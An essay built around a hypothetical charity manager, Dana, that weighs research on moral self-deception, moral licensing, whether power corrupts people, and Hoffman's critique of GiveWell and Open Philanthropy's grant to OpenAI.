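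People with a higher opinion of their own morals, regardless of what they thought of others, behaved slightly better in the games. The correlations were 0.12 for trusting a partner, 0.15 for repaying trust and 0.06 for sharing. The stakes were only a few cents, and experts disagree about whether such games predict behavior elsewhere. Still, the invented figures for Dana's post imply a similar correlation, about 0.12, between thinking yourself good and being suitable.

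### Why believing it would help you get the job

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, a theory he and the psychologist William von Hippel set out at length in 2011. Someone who believes his own story doesn't have to keep it separate from the truth, and he is less likely to give himself away by hesitating or looking nervous. If the theory is right, people should start to think better of themselves when they have somebody to persuade. The idea is close to what the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls corrupted hardware, a brain whose sense of what is right is biased in its owner's favour.

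Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested the theory with an intelligence test. After the test, they told some participants that they could earn money by persuading other people, who played employers, that they had done well. A control group heard nothing about this. Each participant then privately estimated how likely they were to be among the top two in a small group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers and so removed the reason to boast. Those who expected to persuade others were more confident than the control group. More confident participants were also more persuasive, as van der Weele and Schwardmann report in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser*.

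Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, found a similar pattern and part of what causes it. When they could gather information about how they had done, participants who expected to persuade others searched in ways that were likely to bring good news. Dana does the same when she reads her encouraging grant reports twice and the discouraging ones once.

The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random, so debaters can't choose the side they already agree with. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side, and grew more confident in its case. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing arguments from both sides, and when the reward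 for accurate answers was ten times larger.

None of these experiments measured whether people came to believe they were morally good, so applying them to Dana requires a further inference, though a fairly small one. Tappin and McKay point out that moral traits are highly desirable and hard to check, which leaves more room for flattering interpretations than a test score does. The founder's offer gave Dana a side to argue, like a debater assigned a position, and she has been rehearsing the case for herself since.

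The 80 per cent figure was meant to describe unsuitable people who seek such posts, and it could be higher if seeking a post helps to produce the belief. At 90 per cent, her sincerity would raise the chance that she is suitable only from 10 to 10.5 per cent. She could protect herself a little by writing down how suitable she thinks she is, and what would change her mind, before she starts to prepare her case to the founder. If she is like the debaters, hearing the other side afterwards may not be enough.

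### Whether good deeds make people behave worse

Dana may have already done a lot of good. Research on moral licensing suggests that this could be a risk, because people who have just behaved well may feel free to behave worse. To show this effect, researchers have to compare people who did something good with people who did something neutral. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly (2024) uses this requirement to choose studies for a replication project at Berkeley. Comparing them with people who did something bad would not be enough, since those people might behave unusually well afterwards to make amends.

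In one well-known study, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) had people write about their own good traits, and found that they then gave less to charity. Each group had only 14 to 17 people. According to Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, earlier meta-analyses, which pooled many such experiments, put the average effect above 0.30 standard deviations. The best known is by Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015). With an effect of that size, a typical person who had just done something good would behave worse than about 62 per cent of the comparison group.

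Kuper and Bott worry that publication bias may have inflated this figure. Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so an average of published experiments can be too high, or can suggest an effect where none exists. They note that several large replications found no effect or a much smaller one. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports repeats of the work of Sachdeva and her colleagues with 105, 150 and 940 people, all of which failed to reproduce the result. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports another failure to find the effect, in environmentally friendly behaviour.

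*Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, compared experiments in which people were observed with those in which they were not. After correcting for publication bias, it found moderate evidence of a moral licensing effect of about half a standard deviation when people were observed, and moderate evidence of no effect when they were unobserved.

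So the popular version of licensing, in which Dana privately counts her good deeds and allows herself a bad one, has little support. A version that depends on reputation may still hold. If everyone on her staff knows how much she has given away, she can expect them to give her the benefit of the doubt on a questionable decision, so she risks less by making it. She should worry more about what her reputation lets her get away with than about feeling pleased with herself.

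### What past goodness does predict

Moral character is real, and people can sometimes tell who has a good one. *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* reports that people who knew each other well agreed fairly closely about each other's moral character, even after the researchers accounted for the tendency to assume that others are like oneself. People who scored low on honesty and humility, or on how readily they feel guilt, committed a disproportionate share of misconduct, at work and elsewhere. This was true whether they rated themselves or their acquaintances rated them.

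Different claims about one's own morals can also be evidence of different things. In a study of 173 pairs of friends in Hong Kong, *Self-other agreement and criterion-related validity of moral pride and hubris*, people who reported moral pride (roughly, satisfaction at having acted well) were more helpful, while those who reported moral hubris (roughly, a sense of being a superior sort of person) displayed their virtue more. Dana's argument sounds more like moral hubris. "I closed the programme when it failed" would be better evidence than "I am good", even before anyone checked it.

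Past altruism is some evidence of good aims. If Dana has given away a tenth of her income for fifteen years, she is more likely to care about patients than someone who took up the subject last month. But an ambitious cynic might have given the money too, so her giving is the strongest evidence of her aims if she had nothing else to gain from it. Even then, it doesn't show that she can run a large organisation.

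Too much self-doubt also does harm. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 people who seek such posts are suitable. If half of those 100 read the studies above and withdraw because they can't prove that they are good, and none of the unsuitable people withdraw, the founder is left with 950 candidates, of whom 50 would use the post well. The share of suitable candidates falls from 10 per cent to about 5. Such doubts do the most harm when only conscientious people have them. Confidence also helps people to persuade, so a good candidate who doesn't withdraw but keeps apologising for herself may lose to a worse, more confident one.

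A record of sacrifices that other people can check is an imperfect filter for a similar reason. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 suitable people don't have one. Some of them are young, and some have never had the chance to make such a sacrifice. If Dana has no record, her chance of being suitable drops from 10 per cent to a little under 5. She would do better to look for a smaller post where she could build one than to decide that she is a bad person.

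Giving up the belief that she is better than other people may hurt Dana less than she fears. Tappin and McKay found no relation between irrational moral superiority and self-esteem, although people who thought well of their own morals did tend to have higher self-esteem. These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if someone changed her mind. But they give Dana some reason to hope that she can stop believing the other candidates aren't decent people and still think that she is one.

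### Evidence about yourself that is worth having

Dana would like a single measure of how good she is. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, argue that no one is likely to build an accurate one. Someone asked "How moral are you?" has to decide which traits count and how to weigh kindness against honesty, and people decide differently. A researcher who chooses the traits in advance imposes her own view of which ones count. Narrower traits are easier to measure, though still hard.

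Dana should replace the question of whether she is good with smaller questions that have answers. When a programme failed, how many weeks passed before she told the donors? How often did she fund a friend's clinic over one that an independent reviewer had ranked higher? She should go through every such decision in a period she chooses beforehand, because the ones that come to mind are likely to be those she is comfortable with. She should also say in advance which answers would count against her.

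Dunning advises asking what people generally do in the same situation, or asking someone who knows a little about you to predict what you will do. He cites studies in which supervisors and peers predicted surgical trainees' final exam results better than the trainees did, and in which US Navy officers' peers were better than the officers themselves at predicting who would be promoted early. Dana could ask two people who used to work for her to predict, in writing, what she would do if a large grant failed publicly in her first year. Their predictions would be more useful than those of friends who have heard only her side.

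Hearing such opinions doesn't guarantee that Dana will act on them. CORDIS's *Increasing Self-Knowledge to Promote Moral Behavior* describes an EU-funded project on moral self-knowledge whose pilot studies found that reports from peers added little to feedback based on people's own answers. In a larger study, personality feedback was the most effective at getting people to set goals for moral change. But the researchers were measuring motivation, and a former colleague's report can tell Dana something true even if it doesn't change her resolutions.

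Public good deeds are weaker evidence that Dana is good than she probably thinks. People often give others less credit for such deeds when they are done in public, and Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) tested whether people expect more credit for their own. In the first study, people did not expect others to think them any better than someone else who did the same deeds, but in the next two they expected others to see their public good deeds as more principled than someone else's. If Dana lists the gala at which she announced a large gift, the founder may reasonably wonder what Dana got out of it.

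A second piece of evidence adds to the first only if the two are at least partly independent. Suppose Dana has the record of sacrifice that takes her from 10 per cent to 40, then finds an equally strong one from a different job with different witnesses. If the two are independent, her odds rise sixfold again and her chance reaches 80 per cent. If the second record is the same episode, retold by a colleague who heard about it from her, she is still at 40. If both records come from years when she controlled 2 million dollars and a board could overrule her, they are evidence of how she behaves under those conditions.

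## Testing the belief that power will not change you

Dana's fourth premise is that she will keep aiming and judging well once she controls the large fund. Even a small yearly risk of going wrong adds up over the life of a fund. If the risk is 3 per cent a year, her chance of getting through twenty years without going wrong is about 54 per cent.

People who seemed good sometimes do harm once they have power, and there are three common explanations. Power may change them, it may reveal what they were like all along, or the contest for power may favour people who will misuse it.

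If power changes people, Dana's record at the small fund can be accurate and still mislead her, because running the large fund may change her. If power reveals what people are already like, she can learn little from how she acted in front of her board, but a lot from how she acted when nobody was checking. If the contest for power favors people who would misuse it, she may be as good in twenty years as she is now, but being in line for the post is evidence against her. Suppose half of all charity managers would use the post well, and the other half are nine times as likely to pursue it. Then only one in ten of those pursuing it would use it well, the same base rate as in the earlier example.

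### An honest revolutionary

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky offered an evolutionary account of how power could change someone who was honest beforehand. In this account, men who used power to take many wives and give their own children more of the meat left more descendants. But nobody becomes chief by promising to do that. As in Trivers's theory, it helps to believe what one tells others, and the young revolutionary sincerely believes that the present chiefs are corrupt and that the tribe is doomed unless he takes over. Once in power, he enjoys it and tries to keep it, perhaps still thinking that this is best for the tribe. It now seems right to him to put his children first and to take many wives, since he feels he deserves some reward for his work.

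The young man has no secret plan to do any of this. Pleasure in power can evolve without one, just as a taste for sugar can evolve without anyone planning to store fat. It is enough that many past revolutionaries took power, abused it and left descendants who inherited their pleasure in it. The young man doesn't know that he will feel this pleasure, so he can declare his good intentions honestly. If Yudkowsky is right, Dana could search her mind for a hidden wish to abuse the fund, correctly find none, and still not know how she will feel in her third year.

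Yudkowsky felt something like this pleasure himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote an account of the experience, which he never sent anywhere. While writing, he realised that he could tell only his own side and make the reporter look bad, and that nobody would challenge him. Before he had even considered doing it, the thought gave him a tremendous high, which he compares to the high of altruism. He recognised the feeling and sat still for a few minutes until it faded. He thinks he might have acted on it if he hadn't had a name for it, and that we should stop thinking of corrupted people as mutants unlike ourselves.

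He also thinks that people can resist the pull of power and that it is less insidious than self-deception, though he went on to argue for a rule against seizing power even for good ends. He concedes that his account may be a just-so story, an evolutionary tale that fits the facts but nobody has tested. When he first thought of it, he didn't know that hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming tribes and often have no central chief. He says someone would need to retell the story in terms of the kinds of power that existed in such bands, where adult men seem to have kept one another from rising too far. He doesn't do this himself, which is a serious gap, because if our ancestors rarely had much power over one another, evolution had few chances to shape what they did with it.

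One reader suggested that power could corrupt even people with no special appetite for it. People, like crows, test boundaries to find out what they can get away with, and they learn from their successes. Someone who gains power will keep testing and find that they can get away with more and more. The reader thought petty officials were better evidence of corruption than presidents and tyrants, who had fought hard for power and so were unusually fond of it to begin with.

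Another reader pointed out that once people know a temptation is common, they like to collect stories about the times they resisted it. A new chief may have dozens of such stories, some from after he began to abuse his power. Yudkowsky accepted that a few anecdotes, without a systematic record from neutral observers, are no reason to trust someone with unchecked power. That applies to his own story about the reporter and to Dana's memory of turning down a donor's free holiday.

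### Altruism as a mask

The computer scientist Wei Dai asked why people say that power corrupts when "power reveals" might be equally true, or truer. His examples were Mao Zedong, whom people considered sincerely idealistic when he was young, and the early Chinese Communist Party, which seemed to want to learn about democracy and freedom from the West. After reading about their later actions, he found it hard to avoid concluding that altruism is a mask that evolution made us wear while it is useful and drop once we have enough power not to need it.

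Dana might not know she is wearing a mask, so this account and Yudkowsky's both predict much the same career, with years of sincere good work followed by abuse. They differ about the early years. If Dana's altruism depends on needing other people's approval, it should already fail in small matters that nobody will ever hear about, such as how she treats a temporary worker who is leaving that day. Those years may show nothing wrong if power will create a new appetite in her.

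Mao's case doesn't settle which is right. He won a long and violent contest, perhaps because he was already ruthless, and historians rarely write about idealists who gained a little power and used it decently.

The replies to Dai gave several reasons to doubt that altruism is only a mask. One reader thought that morality has four sources. People feel empathy, mostly for those near them. They partly understand why it makes sense to cooperate with people who reason as they do. They avoid some acts because they don't want to be the sort of person who does them. And they follow their culture's moral standards because doing so benefits them, sometimes lying to themselves about why. The reader agreed with Dai that the fourth source stops mattering once someone is secure, but didn't agree about the other three. On this view, how power changes Dana depends on how much of her goodness comes from each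 source.

Matthew Barnett, whose earlier essay Dai had cited, thought that people do most of their harm as a by-product of getting what they want, or by not bothering to help. He also said he had seen no strong case that people become more altruistic as they get richer. Dai answered that billionaires spend a smaller share of their income on themselves than other people do, and that effective altruism gets a disproportionate share of its money from them. But this is a problem for Dai's own theory, since billionaires are about as secure as anyone and some of them still give. They may give to gain status, which Dai listed as a separate worry.

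Another reader objected that Julius Caesar rose by being good at organising violence, not by being altruistic. Dai revised his claim to say that people act morally by the standards of their own culture for as long as that helps them gain power, so they act altruistically only where the culture prizes altruism. The revised claim fits Dana better than Caesar, because she works for a charity, where a reputation for selflessness gets people promoted.

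### Leaders who could pay themselves

Experimenters can assign power at random, so that nobody has to compete for it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom they made leaders. Each leader chose how to divide points worth money between themselves and anonymous followers in the same room. If a leader had one follower, the default gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 and make the follower lose 60.

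The researchers varied power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option that gave them an extra 150 points but reduced the followers' combined points by 180. The table gives the estimated chance that a leader took extra money at the group's expense.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

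The second experiment came closer to Dana's situation, because the participants first had to say how a responsible leader would behave. Only about 3 per cent said such a leader would take extra at the group's expense, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. The 168 leaders then each made fifteen decisions, in three stages of five. All of them began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them got two more followers, and in the third, those 72 also got the fourth option.

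Among leaders who had not endorsed taking extra, 13 of the 67 whose power grew avoided it throughout the last two stages, compared with 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same. The estimated chance that leaders who gained power would take extra in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 per cent at first to 25 per cent with more followers and 39 per cent with the fourth option. For the other leaders, it stayed at around 14 per cent.

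Since the researchers assigned power at random, the difference between the groups can't be due to worse people seeking it. It is harder to tell whether power made the leaders more selfish or revealed selfishness they already had. More than half of the leaders who gained no power also broke the rule they had endorsed, which suggests that much of the selfishness was there already. The extra power also made selfishness more tempting. The fourth option paid three times as much as the third, and a leader with three followers took 20 points from each instead of 60 from one person, which may have felt less unkind. Real power has similar effects. If Dana steers a grant to a friend from a fund of 100 million dollars, the loss to each of the other clinics is too small for anyone to complain about.

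Bendahan and colleagues also tested whether honesty protects people, using a personality questionnaire that the participants had filled in several weeks earlier. The more honest leaders were less likely to take extra at the start, but the researchers found no sign that growing power affected them any less. With 168 leaders, they could have missed a modest protective effect. Someone who starts out more honest also does less harm along the way, even if they get worse at the same rate as everyone else. So Dana's honesty is a point in her favour, but she can't assume that it will keep her from getting worse.

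Power had a stronger effect on leaders with high testosterone. *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, from the University of Melbourne, describes another experiment involving testosterone, in which researchers told half of 206 people that they would be the boss in a group task. The researchers proposed that power corrupts people by making them more narcissistic. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) varied the same two kinds of power as the Swiss team and found that leaders with more followers reasoned less from moral principles. If that happens to Dana, she could get worse at judging her own conduct as she gains power.

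### People to whom being moral matters

Dana may prefer the results of *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012), which studied moral identity, roughly how much being a moral person is part of how someone sees herself. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more likely to act in their own interest, and people with a strong one less likely. The proposed reason is that power made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision, and the others less alert.

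This finding supports the idea that power reveals people's character, and it shows that what is revealed can be good. It also conflicts with the Swiss result, although honesty and moral identity are different traits and the two teams set up power differently. Dana should be careful about taking comfort from the finding, because she and the sincere but mistaken candidate both see themselves as moral. In Tappin and McKay's games, people with a high opinion of their own morals behaved only slightly better than others.

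### Stricter with others than with oneself

Power could also spoil Dana's judgement without making her want anything for herself, by leading her to excuse in herself what she condemns in others. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky, 2010) reports five experiments on this with Dutch students. In the first, 61 students wrote about a time when they had power or lacked it. Half of them then judged whether people may exaggerate their travel expenses. The others rolled dice in private to determine how many lottery tickets they would get, and reported the number themselves. The students who had written about having power judged exaggerated expenses more harshly than those who had written about lacking it, but also claimed more tickets.

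The next three experiments, with 172 students, also used other methods to make people feel powerful, such as having them play a prime minister who gives orders to civil servants. The students judged either themselves or somebody else for speeding, hiding income from the taxman or keeping an abandoned bicycle. Those who felt powerful were more lenient towards themselves than towards others, but those who felt powerless were not.

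In the last experiment, 105 students wrote about power that they either did or did not feel entitled to. Only those who felt entitled to their power showed the double standard, and those who felt they didn't deserve it judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. In the last step of her argument, Dana says that getting the fund proves she deserved it. If the finding is right, believing that would make her easier on herself.

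The finding needs more support. Several key comparisons fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the second author, Diederik Stapel, turned out to have invented data on a large scale. Callaway reported in *Massive Fraud Uncovered in Work by Social Psychologist* (2011) that Stapel often gave colleagues invented data to write up. After the investigation, its chair, Levelt, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications, and serious evidence of fraud in another 10.

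Joris Lammers, first author on *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, did his doctorate under Stapel. He told Callaway that he had worked independently and collected all his doctoral data himself, and the investigators did not suspect his dissertation. The journal's page for the hypocrisy paper shows no retraction notice. Lammers and Stapel also worked together on *Power increases infidelity among men and women* (Lammers, Stoker and colleagues, 2011), which Tilburg University's repository marks as not fraudulent, but that marking doesn't cover the hypocrisy paper. A successful replication by an unconnected team would be better evidence for the hypocrisy finding than the lack of a retraction.

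The results of several of the experiments could also be hard to repeat. In these experiments, students felt powerful because they had just remembered having power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that the effects of this exercise depend on how easily people can recall such a memory.

### What hundreds of studies add up to

*The Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025), the largest review so far, combined 813 samples with nearly 270,000 participants to test a 2003 theory that power turns people's attention towards rewards and away from threats, and so makes them less inhibited. The theory held up well, and power seemed to affect behaviour mainly through people's feelings. This is a little like the surge that Yudkowsky described. But disinhibited behaviour isn't always bad. *Why power makes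 people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) gives the example of a person at the head of the table who speaks first and acts decisively. Dana might need to do that to close a failing programme.

Reviews of moral conduct have found mixed results. Zhang and Wei (2023) combined 132 samples and found that people with more power behaved more unethically, while people with more status, or respect from others, behaved less unethically. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power had no significant overall effect on helping others. The effect varied with whether other people could see the help and how someone asked for it. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that gaining power makes people more helpful than gaining status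 does.

So Kant was wrong to say that power "inevitably" corrupts, at least if that means corrupting every kind of behaviour, but Acton's claim that it "tends to" corrupt still stands. The evidence of harm is strongest where a leader can gain at other people's expense without anyone finding out who did it.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a real fund. Most of the Swiss leaders were about 21. They led for minutes, for sums that averaged $59 in the longer experiment, and never had to face the people they had taken money from. Dana would have staff and auditors, and a reputation to lose. *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (Wei and Jiao, 2025), a Chinese review of 245 samples, distinguishes holding power from feeling powerful. Holding power made people feel powerful, which loosened their restraint, but it also increased their restraint directly. An experiment that produces only the feeling would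 miss this second effect, and so might exaggerate the danger.

Other differences suggest that the experiments understate how much power changes people. A student who gets power for half an hour has no time to gather loyal staff or get used to winning every argument, and he is unlikely to start seeing the money as his own. He also doesn't have to justify to himself, year after year, why he should stay. In *Power shapes power construal*, people who had power tended to describe it in terms of helping others, though the study didn't measure whether they did help. If Dana is like them, she will feel most clearly that the fund is a responsibility when she is most attached to it.

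The best evidence about Dana herself is probably how she changed the last time her power grew. Suppose her budget rose from $200,000 to $2 million five years ago. Somebody who worked for her before and after the increase could say whether she started to interrupt more, took longer to respond to bad news or stopped asking the clinics for their opinion. A tenfold increase can't show what a fiftyfold increase would do, but it is closer to her case than a game played by students.

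### Who ends up in charge

Power would look corrupting without changing anybody if dishonest people were more likely to get it. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) tested this in five studies with 1,366 participants. They measured dominance, a forceful way of getting what one wants from others, by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "Others know it is better to let me have my way." In one study, 179 employees rolled a virtual die five times and needed a total of at least 14 to qualify for some well-paid extra work. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 63 people who reported 14 or more were lying. Dominant people were more likely to lie and more likely to be managers.

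When the researchers took dominance into account, the link between being a manager and lying was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that power and dishonesty may go together because of who seeks power, not because of power itself. But the estimated link shrank by only about a sixth, both in this study and in a later one on breaking Covid rules. Dominance therefore seems to explain a small part of the link, and the rest could be due to other things, including power.

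Kim and Guinote's experiments give the selection account more support. When they made some students managers at random, the managers were, if anything, slightly less willing than their assistants to excuse cheating. The more dominant students enjoyed being managers more and disliked being assistants.

Competing for power gives people reasons to cheat. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants could win the powerful role by reporting a high dice roll. When nobody checked, they reported higher numbers than honest rolling would produce. Li, Chen and Hildreth (2022), in *Powerlessness Also Corrupts*, found that having less power makes people more likely to lie to promote themselves. So staying at the small fund doesn't guarantee that Dana will remain honest, especially if she spends those years trying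 to leave.

These results give Dana a reason to check how she is getting the fund. Neither prestige in the British study nor status in Zhang and Wei's review was associated with more dishonesty. If the founder chose her because clinics and former staff respected her work, selection is less of a worry than if she outmanoeuvred two rivals. The founder's judgement matters too, since forceful people can seem more competent than they are.

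### What seeking power does to the people who seek it

The randomized experiments leave out the years people spend trying to get power. In 2021 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped choose grants for a charitable fund, warned about the effects of those years. He wrote that one should be deeply sceptical whenever the answer to what would do the most good is to get "people like me more money and/or access to power." He was only somewhat less sceptical of plans to create more people like oneself, or to build and fund a community of them. He admitted that he had trouble explaining what seemed so wrong.

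A commenter tried to reconstruct his reasons and came up with six. People have selfish and tribal motives for wanting their own group to have power, so they overestimate how much good it will do. Seeking power takes money and attention away from working out how to solve the problems themselves. Gaining it also feels like progress, which hides that nobody yet knows what to do with it. Power attracts hangers-on, who waste resources and dilute the field. It also distracts people from learning about the subject and discussing it. Finally, the group gradually comes to value power for its own sake.

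The commenter wasn't convinced by this list. He thought the arguments that power is useful were strong, and simple enough to leave little room for bias. Hangers-on seemed to him mainly a sign of seeking power badly, though he admitted this might be hard to avoid. He thought most of the other problems were terrible only for a group that did little except seek power. Another reader pointed out that many entrepreneurs try to get rich first because nobody would fund their more ambitious plans. Elon Musk, for example, started with Zip2 and PayPal, and might not have found backing for a rocket company when he was younger.

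Mowshowitz calls the list a good first attempt, but disagrees that the problems are practical ones that a careful group could avoid. He thinks they arise even in the best circumstances, and that people can reduce but not escape them. They get worse the more attention a group pays to money and power, and they can reverse its values long before money and power are all it cares about. He also thinks that power is usually less useful than people expected, because getting it changes their habits, friends, skills and idea of what is normal. Once they have it, they have to choose between using it and protecting it. Within a group, most of it goes to the members who want it most. But he accepts that money and power are very valuable, so he recommends deep scepticism rather than outright refusal.

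He supports this with his general picture of how organisations work rather than a count of cases, so "unavoidable" is too strong. His judgement of individuals was also fallible. In the same discussion he said he was optimistic about Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, partly because Bankman-Fried had made his money quickly and by being right, without having to navigate social dynamics. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Getting rich quickly may spare people some of the damage of a long climb, but it doesn't make them safe to trust.

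The commenter is right that it matters how much of a group's time goes into seeking power, and Dana can measure that. She has done little seeking, because the founder came to her. To get the government post, she might have to spend three years courting ministers, avoiding public criticism of programmes she knows are failing, and hiring people who are good at politics instead of people who understand clinics. She would arrive knowing less about health than she does now, among colleagues who had only ever seen her seek power. Before she starts, she could write down which failures she would still criticise in public, and ask a former colleague to check each year whether she has criticised them.

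## Checking whether the power has done any good

Even if Dana is good and power would not change her, she might achieve little with the large fund. Her third premise is that the fund will do more good in her hands than in anyone else's. She has directed $2 million a year for five years, so she can at least look at what that money has done. But the good done by power is much harder to check than the good done by a project.

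If an altruist pays a clinic to vaccinate 1,000 children by June, somebody can count the vaccinated children in July, and a count of only 300 would show that the project fell short. If she instead gets the right to set the clinic's budget, no particular result is due by July. She can say that the benefits will come once she has hired better people or built up a reserve, and she can say so again the year after.

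When something good happens, Dana can't see what would have happened if she had not acted. If 1,000 children got their vaccinations at a clinic she funded, and the health ministry would have reached 800 of them anyway, the money accounts for 200. Dana herself may account for none, because another manager might have funded the same clinic.

People also tend to want influence for general purposes. If Dana joins a ministry's advisory committee, she might talk the minister out of one bad idea, fail to stop another, and learn a lot about budgets. She can call any of this a success because she never said what success would be. She would pass her own review whether or not she had done any good, just as a broken fuel gauge would have passed Roxanne's test. As Dana's power grows, more of the people who could tell her the truth work for her or hope for a grant from her.

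### Stickers on one's own chart

All these difficulties come up in *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*, Hoffman's 2017 case against some of the movement's main institutions, one of which had employed him. It begins with a three-year-old whose parents let her earn stickers on a chart for eating vegetables, going to sleep on time and not throwing tantrums, and urged her to earn as many as possible. One morning her parent found her covering the whole chart with stickers, apparently expecting praise. The chart showed how well she was behaving only while somebody else gave out the stickers.

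Hoffman treats trust as a kind of credit. Anyone who asks for control implies that their record justifies it, and people who hand over control before they see results are making a loan, which the borrower repays with results. He worries about borrowers who cite the first loan as a reason for a second, larger one. He compares this to Bernie Madoff's fraud, in which investors believed they were earning about 10 per cent a year and mostly reinvested, so Madoff seldom had to pay out. Madoff knew that his returns were false, and Hoffman doesn't accuse effective altruists of inventing theirs. But trust can keep growing this way even if nobody is lying, as prices do in a speculative bubble.

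Hoffman's main example is GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends those it thinks do the most good per dollar. GiveWell estimated each charity's results in advance from randomised trials, and checked that the charity was doing the work. Hoffman calls this an excellent way to make a prediction. But when GiveWell reported its own impact, it counted visits to its website and "money moved", meaning the donations people made because of its recommendations. Both figures measure how much people trusted GiveWell. Money moved is a cost, and it does good only if the charity achieves more with it than the donors would have achieved otherwise.

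One of GiveWell's early favourites was VillageReach, which worked on the logistics of immunisation in Mozambique. GiveWell estimated that VillageReach could save a life for $1,000, and directed more than $2 million to it, enough to save about 2,000 lives at that price. In late 2011 GiveWell took the charity off its top list, explaining on its public page that VillageReach had limited room for more funding. When Hoffman asked about long-run results, GiveWell replied that it hadn't made checking them a priority, because it had found problems with the charity's expansion and reasons to doubt its conclusion about the pilot.

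GiveWell's impact page still included the $2 million in its total. Hoffman thought GiveWell should subtract money it had steered to a programme it no longer believed in. That may be too harsh, since a disappointing programme can still do some good, and the right deduction depends on what the donors would have done instead. But it was misleading to keep counting the money without comment.

GiveWell also recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell had evidence that the nets arrived and that people used them, but no direct evidence of what then happened to malaria in those places. The foundation shared some figures on malaria cases in 2016, but thought them too unreliable to show a trend. GiveWell said it hadn't prioritised analysing them closely and didn't plan to keep tracking the foundation's progress in collecting them. Hoffman wrote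 that GiveWell "simply stopped checking".

### From recommending charities to buying influence

Hoffman describes three stages in the work of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, each of which required a higher opinion of their own judgement. At first GiveWell only chose among existing charities, so it had to know better than other donors. Then its branch GiveWell Labs, which became Open Philanthropy, began to help design new programmes, so it had to judge plans about as well as a charity's founder could. In the last stage, Open Philanthropy paid for influence over an organisation without having a specific programme in mind.

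Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory and now one of the leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. It expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. OpenAI's backers had already committed $1 billion.

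Hoffman asked how Open Philanthropy knew that Karnofsky's judgement was better than that of OpenAI's founders. As far as he could see, the evidence was that Open Philanthropy had funded other programmes and expected them to succeed, because it had chosen them much as GiveWell chose charities. It was asking for more trust before anyone knew how those programmes had done.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more deeply after three years, asking whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities and/or changes in our thinking". That is more than many funders promise. But the partnership could hardly fail this test, because a change in thinking would be enough to pass, and anyone who attends a laboratory's meetings every week for three years will change their thinking about something. Open Philanthropy also didn't name an outsider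 to carry out the reviews.

It left the aim open because it found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, and thought that working closely with OpenAI would help it respond to many possible situations. This is a good argument for wanting influence, since a fixed plan is less useful when the future is uncertain. But without a stated aim, the decision to grant the influence rests almost entirely on trust in the person who will have it.

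The people involved also had close personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. Hoffman said these ties weren't his central objection and wouldn't have worried him if the case for the grant had been clear. But they do make an outside reviewer more important, because it is hard to tell housemates that a grant to their laboratory was wasted.

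Hoffman was less hostile to the grant than his title suggests. He agreed with Open Philanthropy about the risks of AI, thought the grant might be a small improvement, and accepted that insiders might know things that are hard to explain to outsiders. But he thought the grant could make OpenAI look like a better guardian of safety than it was. He advised people to wait for results before trusting Open Philanthropy with more.

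Meanwhile, the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of the movement's main organisations, had set up four funds and was inviting donors to let the fund managers decide where their money went. Every manager worked for GiveWell or Open Philanthropy. According to Hoffman, the movement had begun by telling donors that money goes further in poor countries and giving examples of good charities. Next it asked them to trust its recommendations, including unusual projects run by friends. By 2017, it was asking them to trust whoever its leaders trusted. Dana does the same in step 6 of her argument, when she treats getting the fund as proof that she deserved it.

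### What readers said in reply

Hoffman himself thought GiveWell did unusually well for a major funder. He contrasted it with the Gates Foundation, whose report on its impact had simply described how much the developing world had improved. GiveWell claimed credit only for what it had done itself. It had also published the facts he was using against it, including its remark about the malaria data, which made it easier to criticise than a less open organisation would have been.

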